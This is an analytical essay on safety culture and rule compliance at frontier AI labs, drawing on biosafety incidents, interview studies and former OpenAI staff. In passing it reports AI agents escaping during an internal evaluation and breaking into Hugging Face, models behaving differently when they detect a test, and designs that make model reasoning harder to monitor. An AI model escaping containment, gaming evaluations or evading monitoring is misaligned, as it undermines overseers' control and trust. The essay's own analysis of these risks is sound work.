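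The researchers dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

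Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The investigation reportedly began after a September article described a new design that made a model's reasoning less visible to people.

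Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reasons to protect its designs, and OpenAI may be unable to publish some of its evidence. Some evidence also supports its claim that it tolerates dissent. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that Balesni posted publicly on 10 September that he thought AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans, and that Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. However, the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that OpenAI told him in 2024 it was firing him for taking security concerns to the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI accused him, too, of sharing sensitive information, which he denied.

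A company can easily tolerate a general warning because it reveals no secrets. But an outside evaluator checking whether a model's reasoning can still be monitored needs some information about the design, which the company wants to protect. The most useful hazard information is therefore often the riskiest to share. SB 53 might cover Korbak's internal warnings if they met its threshold, but it would not protect a conversation with METR.

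Wang said the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next. If Morrison and Milliken are right about rumour, some colleagues will believe this even if the company's account is accurate. OpenAI could limit the damage by writing down what staff may tell outside evaluators and letting an independent person review the evidence in these cases. It would also be worth checking whether staff now contact outside evaluators less often.

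### Leaving and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives them more time to complain. One of his cases was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to the lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses.

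A safety team can lose its best critics through resignation. Suppose three members would each independently object to a particular risky experiment with a probability of one half. The chance that at least one objects is 88 per cent. If two of them resign and their replacements keep quiet, it falls to 50 per cent.

At least seven people working on the safety of very advanced AI left OpenAI in the months after November 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Two of the seven did not leave by choice but were dismissed over alleged leaks. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on those trying to publish research about the risks. This is the kind of harm to the remaining group that one would expect from Hirschman's argument.

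But leaving can also help a person be heard. Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for advanced AI, left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because it limited what he could publish. He also thought that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, Fortune (2024) reported. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build more powerful models, Wang responded with her own public warning. Hirschman thought organisations could tame critics who stay by giving them the role of official dissenter, so that everybody comes to expect their objections and nobody acts on them.

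Resignations are weak evidence about how a lab treats its staff, because those who leave may be more pessimistic about AI than those who stay, and satisfied employees seldom publish essays about how they are treated. A resignation is more informative when the person gives up a lot to leave, as Kokotajlo expected to, or when several people from one team independently describe the same event. A lab could learn more by asking everyone who leaves which worries they had raised, whom they told and what happened next.

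## What biosafety history shows about compliance

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists raised doubts about their own work, and the people who could stop it listened. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer class that she and her supervisor, Paul Berg, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and he telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment, although no rule required him to.

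*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission, describes how biologists turned this caution into rules. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked researchers to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combine DNA from different sources, until someone had assessed the hazards. In February 1975 Berg's organising committee invited 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, to a conference at Asilomar, California, to discuss how the work could resume. The day the conference ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

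Cook-Deegan knows of no violation during the voluntary pause. Companies also joined the pause, and Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled in 1983 that his organisation had halted work until after Asilomar. But the pause was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody inspected them. The first known breach of the guidelines came about seven months after NIH issued them.

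### The race to clone insulin

In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing several others, including Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, to clone the rat insulin gene. The UCSF researchers wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid (a small ring of DNA that can carry a gene into bacteria) that their colleagues had designed. Under the guidelines, the director of NIH had to certify a plasmid before anyone could use it.

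In mid-January the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322, pending more data. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had made it, called a colleague from Miami with the news. The colleague called Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich didn't know that approval was different from certification. He told William Rutter, the department head, that he was going ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with a different gene.

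It was an easy mistake to make because NIH often announced even formal certifications by phone, and its office for recombinant DNA admitted it was "desperately understaffed". The advisory committee met only quarterly, though a few days could matter to the competing research groups.

The group's conduct after 4 February is harder to excuse. At a meeting that day, Ullrich and others learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones, but they went on growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. UCSF's biosafety committee later wrote that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for this. In mid-March Rutter spoke informally with NIH's deputy director. He later testified that he had meant to convey what had happened "but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. According to UCSF, he then repeated the work with a different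 plasmid, which NIH certified in April. Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory where Ullrich worked, announced the cloned gene at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach.

The people responsible for enforcing the rule were among the last to find out. The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee heard rumours through a technician in May. The director of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently heard in September, when a reporter from *Science* called him. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly under strict guidelines when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. It also reported the UCSF researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, although six weeks had passed.

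In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case between the university and Eli Lilly reached a harsher conclusion, finding that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and that the gene sequences they published came from the forbidden plasmid. Goodman's notes of a call to the biotechnology company Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved." Much of the evidence about the sequences came from Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard group, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance. The Federal Circuit's *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997) reversed the judge's ruling that the university could not enforce its patents, but nobody in the case disputed that the breach had happened.

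The plasmid turned out to be safe, and NIH certified it that July. The researchers had judged the danger correctly, which probably made it easier to carry on. They also had a reason beyond their own careers to keep quiet, because Congress was considering bills to regulate the whole field. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of a violation that spring might have led to a stricter law, which NIH's leaders also wanted to avoid. When a profession has promised to regulate itself, both the person who breaks a rule and the official who hears about it may prefer an informal phone call to a report.

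### Birmingham and the case for hurry

UCSF is a much clearer example of hurry weakening compliance than the best-known British case. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) examined the infection of Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox research laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Doctors diagnosed her with smallpox on 24 August 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered.

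Later accounts often attribute the 1978 Birmingham smallpox outbreak to haste. The World Health Organization wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus, Birmingham was due to stop its smallpox work at the end of that year, and the laboratory had sped up its work to finish in time. Britain had also had a warning in 1973, when two people died of smallpox that came from a London laboratory. A public inquiry then recommended stricter precautions.

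Shooter and his colleagues asked whether the laboratory had broken the safety rules, whether the rules were too weak, or whether something had happened that nobody had planned for. They could not question Parker or Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, because both had died. They reached no definite conclusion about how the virus got to Parker. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, but magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university disputed much of Shooter's assessment.

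Shooter's team was also in an awkward position to judge, because four of its six members belonged to the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which had recommended approving the Birmingham laboratory. The team did devote a chapter to that decision. Nobody knows how the virus escaped, so nobody can say that following the rules more carefully would have contained it, and Birmingham is therefore weak evidence about the effects of hurry.

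### Repairs and rooms that nobody owned

In August 2007, cattle near Pirbright in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease. A government-funded institute and a vaccine company worked with the virus on a site there, and were supposed to keep it from escaping in their waste water. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old, damaged drains. An official review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that people had known for years that the drains needed work, but had not settled who should pay. Safety researchers class the escape as an engineering failure, which is accurate but leaves out the disagreement over funding the repairs.

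In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, who later held a senior post in the Soviet biological weapons programme and then defected, described a lapse that lasted hours. He wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it, but the supervisor did not enter this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there, and the Soviet government never published an inquiry that could confirm his account. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues did trace the spores to the facility by showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of it.

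If Alibek was right, the workers knew the filter was missing and tried to pass the information on. They had a rule for doing so but used a handwritten note instead, which looked like a reasonable substitute but failed the first time someone didn't see it.

A safety lapse can last for decades when nobody is responsible for a shared space. In July 2014, staff moving laboratories on the NIH campus near Washington found old vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. NIH had missed the vials in the 1980s, when the World Health Organization asked laboratories to destroy their smallpox or send it to one of two official stores, and again in 2003, when laboratories had to register their most dangerous pathogens. Complying with either rule depended on someone checking the room. *Update BRP Draft Report*, Bernard's presentation on the findings of an NIH review panel, lists among the causes that nobody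 was responsible for infectious materials there.

### Samples that everyone thought were dead

Scientists often treat a pathogen to kill it so that colleagues can study it in an ordinary laboratory. Most of the strict precautions no longer apply after the treatment, so the colleagues' safety depends on whether it worked. In three cases, official investigators found that it had not.

| Case | What should have happened | What people did | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
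|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS at a Beijing virology institute, 2004 | Live virus stays in the high-security laboratory | Staff used supposedly dead virus in an ordinary one without confirming that it was dead | Weeks at least | Researchers, and then a nurse who had treated one of them, fell ill |
| Anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, 2014 | Only sterile material leaves the high-security laboratory | Staff sent out samples after a procedure they had not shown to be reliable | About a week | A scientist noticed growth in a test sample that had earlier looked clear |
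| Anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, 2015 | Only dead spores go out to other laboratories | Staff relied on a test that could miss survivors | More than ten years | A company in Maryland found live spores in a sample it had received |

Nobody fell ill in the two American cases. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 11 cases of SARS and 747 people exposed in Beijing. SARS had already escaped from laboratories in Singapore in August 2003 and Taiwan that December, so the staff in Beijing had two recent warnings.

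CDC's own investigators thought the most important cause in Atlanta was the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff. The scientists had changed how they worked, and nobody outside the group had an occasion to ask whether the new way was good enough. Harran's chemists at UCLA had been in much the same position.

Dugway is more troubling because its staff did test their spores. By July 2015 the Defense Department had traced live spores to 86 laboratories, and 17 of the 33 treated batches still in Dugway's stock contained some. Suppose three spores survive in a batch and staff test a twentieth of it. The chance of missing all three is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. A weak test can reassure people for years, because the laboratories receive a certificate that the spores are dead and have little reason to check, and the absence of complaints then makes the test look reliable. Staff could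 have obeyed the rule perfectly and still sent out live anthrax, so in Shooter's terms at least part of the failure lay in the rule.

### Counting infections and escapes

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports for laboratory accidents from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of pathogens from containment. They attributed 69.3 per cent of the infections to procedural error.

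This percentage is a poor measure of non-compliance. Blacksell and colleagues counted suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones, and their category includes inadequate training, so it mixes people who ignored a rule with people who never learned it. The percentage also depends heavily on one kind of salmonella, which caused 154 of the infections, including 109 in a single American outbreak among students and laboratory employees. Procedural error accounts for 150 of those 154 infections, but only about 41 per cent of the other 155.

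The totals depend on who reports accidents. The United States had 238 of the 309 infections, a share that probably reflects its reporting practices more than carelessness. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Severe cases are more likely to reach a journal than mild ones. And when a disease is already spreading in a city, a technician who catches it at work may reasonably assume that the infection came from outside the laboratory.

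The number of infections found also depends on how researchers collect the data. In 1951 two American scientists surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and learned of 1,342 infections, more than four times as many as Blacksell and colleagues found in two decades of reports published worldwide. Laboratories have probably become safer since then, but surveys also turn up cases that go unpublished. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues extended the period to 2024 and analysed 712 infections. Three more years can hardly account for all of the increase, so the earlier search must have missed or excluded many cases.

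Counting incidents also hides how much they differ in size. Several of the 16 escapes infected nobody. In another, at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, the use of expired disinfectant led to 10,528 infections with brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock.

### Committees, officers and registers

Universities set up their own biosafety committees under the 1976 guidelines, and many now also employ biosafety officers to advise researchers and inspect their labs. UCSF's committee did not detect the breach in 1977. When its chairman reported it at a meeting in June, the members did not understand that anyone had broken a rule.

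In the other known violation from this period, researchers played committees off against one another. Martin Cline, a physician at UCLA, wanted to treat a blood disease by giving patients genetically altered cells. Two committees had authority over the proposal, and at first each deferred to the other. Cline then promised to cut up the DNA so that the recombinant DNA rules would not apply. Cook-Deegan considers this change arguably more dangerous and less likely to help patients. In July 1980 Cline treated two patients abroad, using the recombinant DNA after all. The day after he finished, the university committee that protects research subjects rejected his proposal.

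Rumours among scientists led NIH to investigate. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, but the main damage was to his reputation. Cook-Deegan considers that a fitting penalty if Cline had acted to enhance his reputation. UCSF's researchers had faced "no further action". In both cases, gossip did more than the official channels to reveal the facts.

The strongest American controls apply to "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress began regulating their transfer in 1996 and their possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories must register, submit to inspections, and report any release, and the FBI vets their staff. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, CDC received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 11 involved infections and none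 involved a death or further spread, so most of what the authorities learned came from near misses.

There is much less evidence that the programme made people more careful. Blacksell and colleagues attribute only 42 of the 309 infections to pathogens in the two most dangerous classes. This may be because the rules are strict or because fewer people handle those pathogens. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the programme knew of 10 incidents since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The auditors found 11 more that the programme had missed. Staff also mishandled anthrax in 2014 at CDC, one of the two agencies that run the programme.

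Canada also requires laboratories to report accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine infections, most of them in well-educated people with years of experience. Nine cases are few, and most people who work with pathogens are well educated anyway. Still, it would be a mistake to expect basic training alone to prevent accidents like these.

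The United States tightened its rules after the anthrax incidents, requiring laboratories from 2017 to validate their methods for killing select agents. In May 2025, an executive order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers some work that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order also directed the White House science office to replace the 2024 oversight policy within 120 days, a deadline the office missed. A researcher who violates the order can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding, as can the researcher's institution. This penalty gives institutions a strong reason to supervise their staff. It also makes admitting an honest mistake much riskier, and the UCSF researchers stayed quiet even though they had less to lose.

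### How far the comparison with AI goes

Biologists sort pathogens into four risk groups and laboratories into four containment levels. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the containment levels. A scientist who orders a known virus can look up its risk group and choose a suitable laboratory before opening the vial. An AI developer often has to run a new model to find out what it can do, so there is reason to contain the model even while testing how much containment it needs.

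The insulin race is a closer parallel than smallpox. Nobody was sure how dangerous recombinant DNA was, so NIH forbade each new plasmid until someone produced evidence that it was safe. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, and it meant waiting several months to use a plasmid that proved harmless. Governments relaxed the restrictions as the evidence came in. A frontier lab that kept every new model under its strictest controls until testing was complete would face similar delays, often for models that turned out not to need those controls. Its researchers would face the same temptation as Ullrich's colleagues, particularly if they were right that the model was safe.

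The sampling errors at Dugway can also occur in AI evaluations, which test a small part of what a model might do and can miss rare behaviour. Evaluations have a further problem that spore tests don't, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. A gap in containment can also be a much greater risk with an AI agent than with a virus. The virus at Pirbright escaped when water happened to carry it through a crack, but an AI agent trained to find security flaws may try one exit after another until one works.

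AI groups have one advantage, because computers can record almost everything that happens on them. Shooter's team tested cabinets, filters and air currents but could not determine how the virus had reached Parker. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert in June 2026, staff traced the traffic to a particular evaluation while the agents were still running.

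## What studies and insiders report about AI research groups

Computer logs can show what an AI agent did, but finding out why the people on call let it continue requires watching them work or asking them. No independent researcher appears to have published an ethnography of a frontier lab comparable to Huising and Silbey's work on university laboratories. Most of the evidence about AI groups comes from interviews at technology companies in general, from journalists, and from former members.

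### Many interviews, little watching

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on "responsible AI", the industry's term for making AI fair, private, transparent and safe. Interviews were the main method in these studies, which appeared between 2019 and August 2025. The 106 studies that used interviews had an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the studies offer little evidence about Chinese labs.

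Interviews are a good way to learn what people think their colleagues expect of them, but they often miss habits that people no longer notice. In one of the few field studies in the review, Passi and Jackson found that practitioners had recorded too little about how they chose their measures, which made their evaluation results ambiguous. Interviews might miss this problem because people may not think to mention records that nobody keeps.

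More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. This agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because many of the interviewees did the neglected work themselves, and people tend to say their own work needs more staff. The specific complaints are more convincing. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners described deadlines so short that they could check for bias only superficially.

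Deng and colleagues also found progress. In the earlier studies, people tested for bias mostly on their own initiative or after a public scandal, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. Since 2023, more companies have run regular tests and employed specialised staff, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. The 26 practitioners Vaast interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Because she went back to the same people, a change in who volunteered can't explain the difference. But this was their impression, and companies may have changed what they said about ethics more than what they did.

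Teams can also test routinely but badly. In another of the reviewed studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Checking only whether the team had tested its model would not have revealed this problem.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Researchers inside a company can get access that outsiders can't, but they also have to consider their employer's interests.

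### Volunteers, entrepreneurs and suppliers

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* is one of the most detailed early studies, though it describes a fairly distant period. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. Eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Some volunteers didn't know how to present the work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to be deployed.

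Most interviewees described their organisations as reacting to outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Some used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One person circulated screenshots of a system's worst results to win support. These tactics sometimes worked, but they depended on someone being willing to make a nuisance of themselves. By October 2020, some interviewees had left their organisations.

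Rakova and colleagues found participants partly by asking interviewees to recommend others, which tends to select people who know and agree with one another. They recorded only 11 of the interviews, and several participants asked to check the notes to protect their anonymity. They also excluded anyone whose job was purely research, so their findings mainly concern people close to products and are less informative about the people who decide whether an experiment should continue.

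Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The researchers called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because the job made them responsible for changing how others worked but gave them little authority to do it. Product launches took priority. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the ethics staff relied on. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

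The reorganisations also matter for safety at frontier labs, because a safety researcher without formal power needs engineers who trust her enough to answer awkward questions. Whenever the company moves those engineers to another team, she may have to build that trust again with others.

Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Developers usually assemble AI systems from parts that other people made, and many of these engineers thought the questions in ethics guidelines were for someone earlier or later in the chain. Someone who built a general-purpose component couldn't know how customers would use it, and the customers couldn't see how it worked. Each position is reasonable, but together they can leave a hazard that nobody examines. One of Rakova's interviewees had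 the same difficulty within a single company, where colleagues responded to a new concern by asking whose job it was.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community of people who worry about severe risks from advanced AI. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another and have spread the community's ideas through companies, universities and policy organisations. The study suggests that some safety staff arrive with norms they learned elsewhere, much as Hui Ding brought his lab-coat habit to UCLA from Johns Hopkins, though it did not examine any lab's daily work. Such staff may be more willing to object than their colleagues. They may also share blind spots, since they have read the same forums and often know one another.

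### Reporters and former staff

The journalist Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI is probably the closest thing to fieldwork at a frontier lab that an outsider has published. She spent three days at its office in 2019, when the company was much smaller, and reported that competition and the need for money were eroding its founding commitment to openness. For *Empire of AI* (2025), she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff, without the company's cooperation, and used internal documents and correspondence. She described growing secrecy and a long conflict between people who wanted to release products and people who feared the consequences.

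Ninety people is a far larger sample from one lab than any of the academic studies has, and a reporter can check people's memories against documents. But journalists look for conflict, and the staff most willing to meet a reporter secretly are probably not typical. An ethnographer would also have observed meetings where nothing went wrong.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described the company largely favourably in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), published soon after he left. He praised its "strong bias to action" and said that people started projects without asking permission, good ideas could come from anyone, and the company changed direction quickly when it learned something new. His team took Codex from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. He thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. He also found more safety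 work than outsiders might expect, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and wished OpenAI would publish more of it.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in May 2024 with a much less favourable view. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety culture. Such a general complaint is hard to check, but Fortune later reported that his team had never received the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. French-Owen joined at about the time Leike left and worked on a product, so both men could be accurately describing their own part of the company.

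Critics have also left other labs. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Tech Brew (2026), he had felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma did not describe a particular decision, so his letter is weak evidence about what Anthropic did, but it suggests that people can feel this pressure even at a company that puts safety at the centre of its public identity.

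### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (October 2026), is more useful because it contains a testable argument. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He therefore often saw what the company was willing to tell the public about a model's dangers. But because his job was to report on safety, he may have known less about how researchers ran their experiments.

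He begins with what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". That is nearly true by definition, since nobody can learn from errors without making some, but the errors could all be small.

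Robinson's next premise is that failures, though small now, will grow in scale as systems become more capable. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, among other incidents. A few incidents can't establish a trend, particularly when the company is also running far more agents than before. But the mechanism is plausible, because a chatbot that can only write text needs a person to do harm with it, while an agent that can write and run its own attacks may do a lot of harm before anyone notices.

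The last premise is that some failures would leave no chance to learn from them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any nuclear meltdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he thinks current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release, so he doesn't expect tests to catch every such danger in advance. He concludes that if this is the situation, the time for trial and error is over. His argument depends on that condition, which most headlines left out.

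Trial and error becomes safer only if a company's skill at preventing failures improves faster than the possible damage grows, and the two sides would have to settle whether it does. Suppose a company's first launch has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, and the company learns enough from each launch to cut that chance by a fifth. The chance that it ever has a serious failure then never exceeds about 40 per cent, however many models it launches. But if the damage from such a failure grows by half with each launch, the expected damage rises by 20 per cent each time (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), and by the twelfth launch it is more than seven times what it was at the first. Nobody has published good estimates of how fast prevention improves or how fast the possible damage grows.

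Robinson blames the safety method on the people who chose it, who he says have succeeded through extreme confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the method starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he thinks new rules or laws won't be enough without a change in culture. His complaint that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next could be checked by measuring the time between launches and how much of it went to safety tests. His claim about overconfidence is harder to test, because almost any failure could look like the result of it.

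### The case for learning from releases

OpenAI explained its reasons for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected very powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019. It later expected a long series of gradually improving systems, and concluded that the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one while its mistakes still do limited harm. It also reasoned that users will find faults and misuses that testers missed, and that everyone else will have time to adapt.

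If a lab keeps its models private until they are proven safe but goes on improving them, the public will eventually get a much more powerful system with no experience of the ones in between. OpenAI was worried about this kind of sudden jump.

Robinson can accept most of this. According to Mint, he wants better science before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. A company could still release what it has already built and learn from it. The disagreement is over when to build the next system. OpenAI's argument for releasing models does little to excuse the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal evaluation. No customer was learning to use the agents, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

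OpenAI told Robinson that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it is working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this account, since tests revealed the problem before the public had the model. The pauses in training are more ambiguous evidence, because a company that solved problems only as they arose would also pause after its agents had escaped.

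Nuclear power and aviation, which Robinson wants labs to imitate, learned many of their lessons from disasters, as Tom's Hardware points out. Labs may therefore be unable to give up trial and error entirely. A more modest version of his argument would be that labs should make their errors where they can do little harm, and should have to show beforehand that the harm can't be greater.

### Where admirers and critics agree

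Former staff disagree about whether OpenAI is careful enough, but they describe some of the same habits. French-Owen admired a company where people acted without waiting for permission and shipped a product in seven weeks. Robinson objected to constant sprints and to confidence that any problem could be fixed later. Their agreement that the company moved fast is probably the best evidence in any of these memoirs. French-Owen admired the speed and had no reason to make it up, which makes Robinson's complaint about it more believable.

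The speed doesn't show whether people neglected safety. If anyone in a group can start something, anyone may also be able to stop something, and French-Owen's colleagues could presumably have acted as quickly on a danger. But starting a project without permission mostly uses one's own time, while stopping an experiment uses up somebody else's, so a norm that encourages people to start projects may not make them any more willing to stop experiments. French-Owen's account would be more informative about safety if it described what happened when an engineer wanted to ship and a colleague objected.

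In nearly all the accounts, from the ethics staff in Ali's study to Leike and Robinson, launches determine the pace of work. Safety work also often depends on particular people who push for it, like the volunteers in Rakova's study, although the newer studies find more formal roles. People also often assume that a hazard is someone else's responsibility. The evidence for this last norm comes mainly from the interview studies, and nobody has shown that it is as common in frontier labs, where the people who train a model often work in the same company as those who test and release it.

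Hao's reporting and French-Owen's essay both mention secrecy. It protects valuable designs, but engineers may not know what a neighbouring team is testing. An engineer who sees strange traffic on a shared server can't easily recognise it if nobody has told her about the experiment that produced it.

### Who speaks and who doesn't

The number of public resignations is very weak evidence of how many employees share the same worries. In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 staff, 15 people would speak out if 5 per cent thought its culture was dangerous and one in ten of those said so publicly. Fifteen would also speak out if half the staff thought so but only one in a hundred of them said so publicly. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how willing employees are to speak out, which depends on their shares, their contracts and what happened to the last person who did.

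Lists of departures can also mislead if each one is counted as independent confirmation of the same diagnosis. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* groups Robinson with five other people who left in 2026, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton from Anthropic and three people from Google DeepMind. The six worked at different companies, and people who leave read one another's statements. Robinson himself wrote that he was joining a parade of former colleagues. News stories also mix different complaints. Tech Brew reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the same week as Sharma's letter, because of advertising in ChatGPT, which is not evidence about how researchers handle alerts.

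Some readers responded to Robinson's essay by proposing that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. The information would help, though it could point either way. Someone who has already sold their shares can be honest without losing money, while someone who still holds them loses money if the criticism lowers their value. The same disclosure would also be useful from people who write admiringly about a former employer.

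Most of this evidence leaves out people who stay, some of whom are content and some frightened. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should perhaps have stayed to press for change, but found that nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Colleagues who stayed may know whether he was right. An independent researcher could find out by interviewing every member of a few teams, including those who have left, and asking them all who noticed the same recent alert, what they thought their manager wanted, and whether anyone considered stopping the run. The lab would have to allow publication without controlling which answers were included.

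## Missed warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

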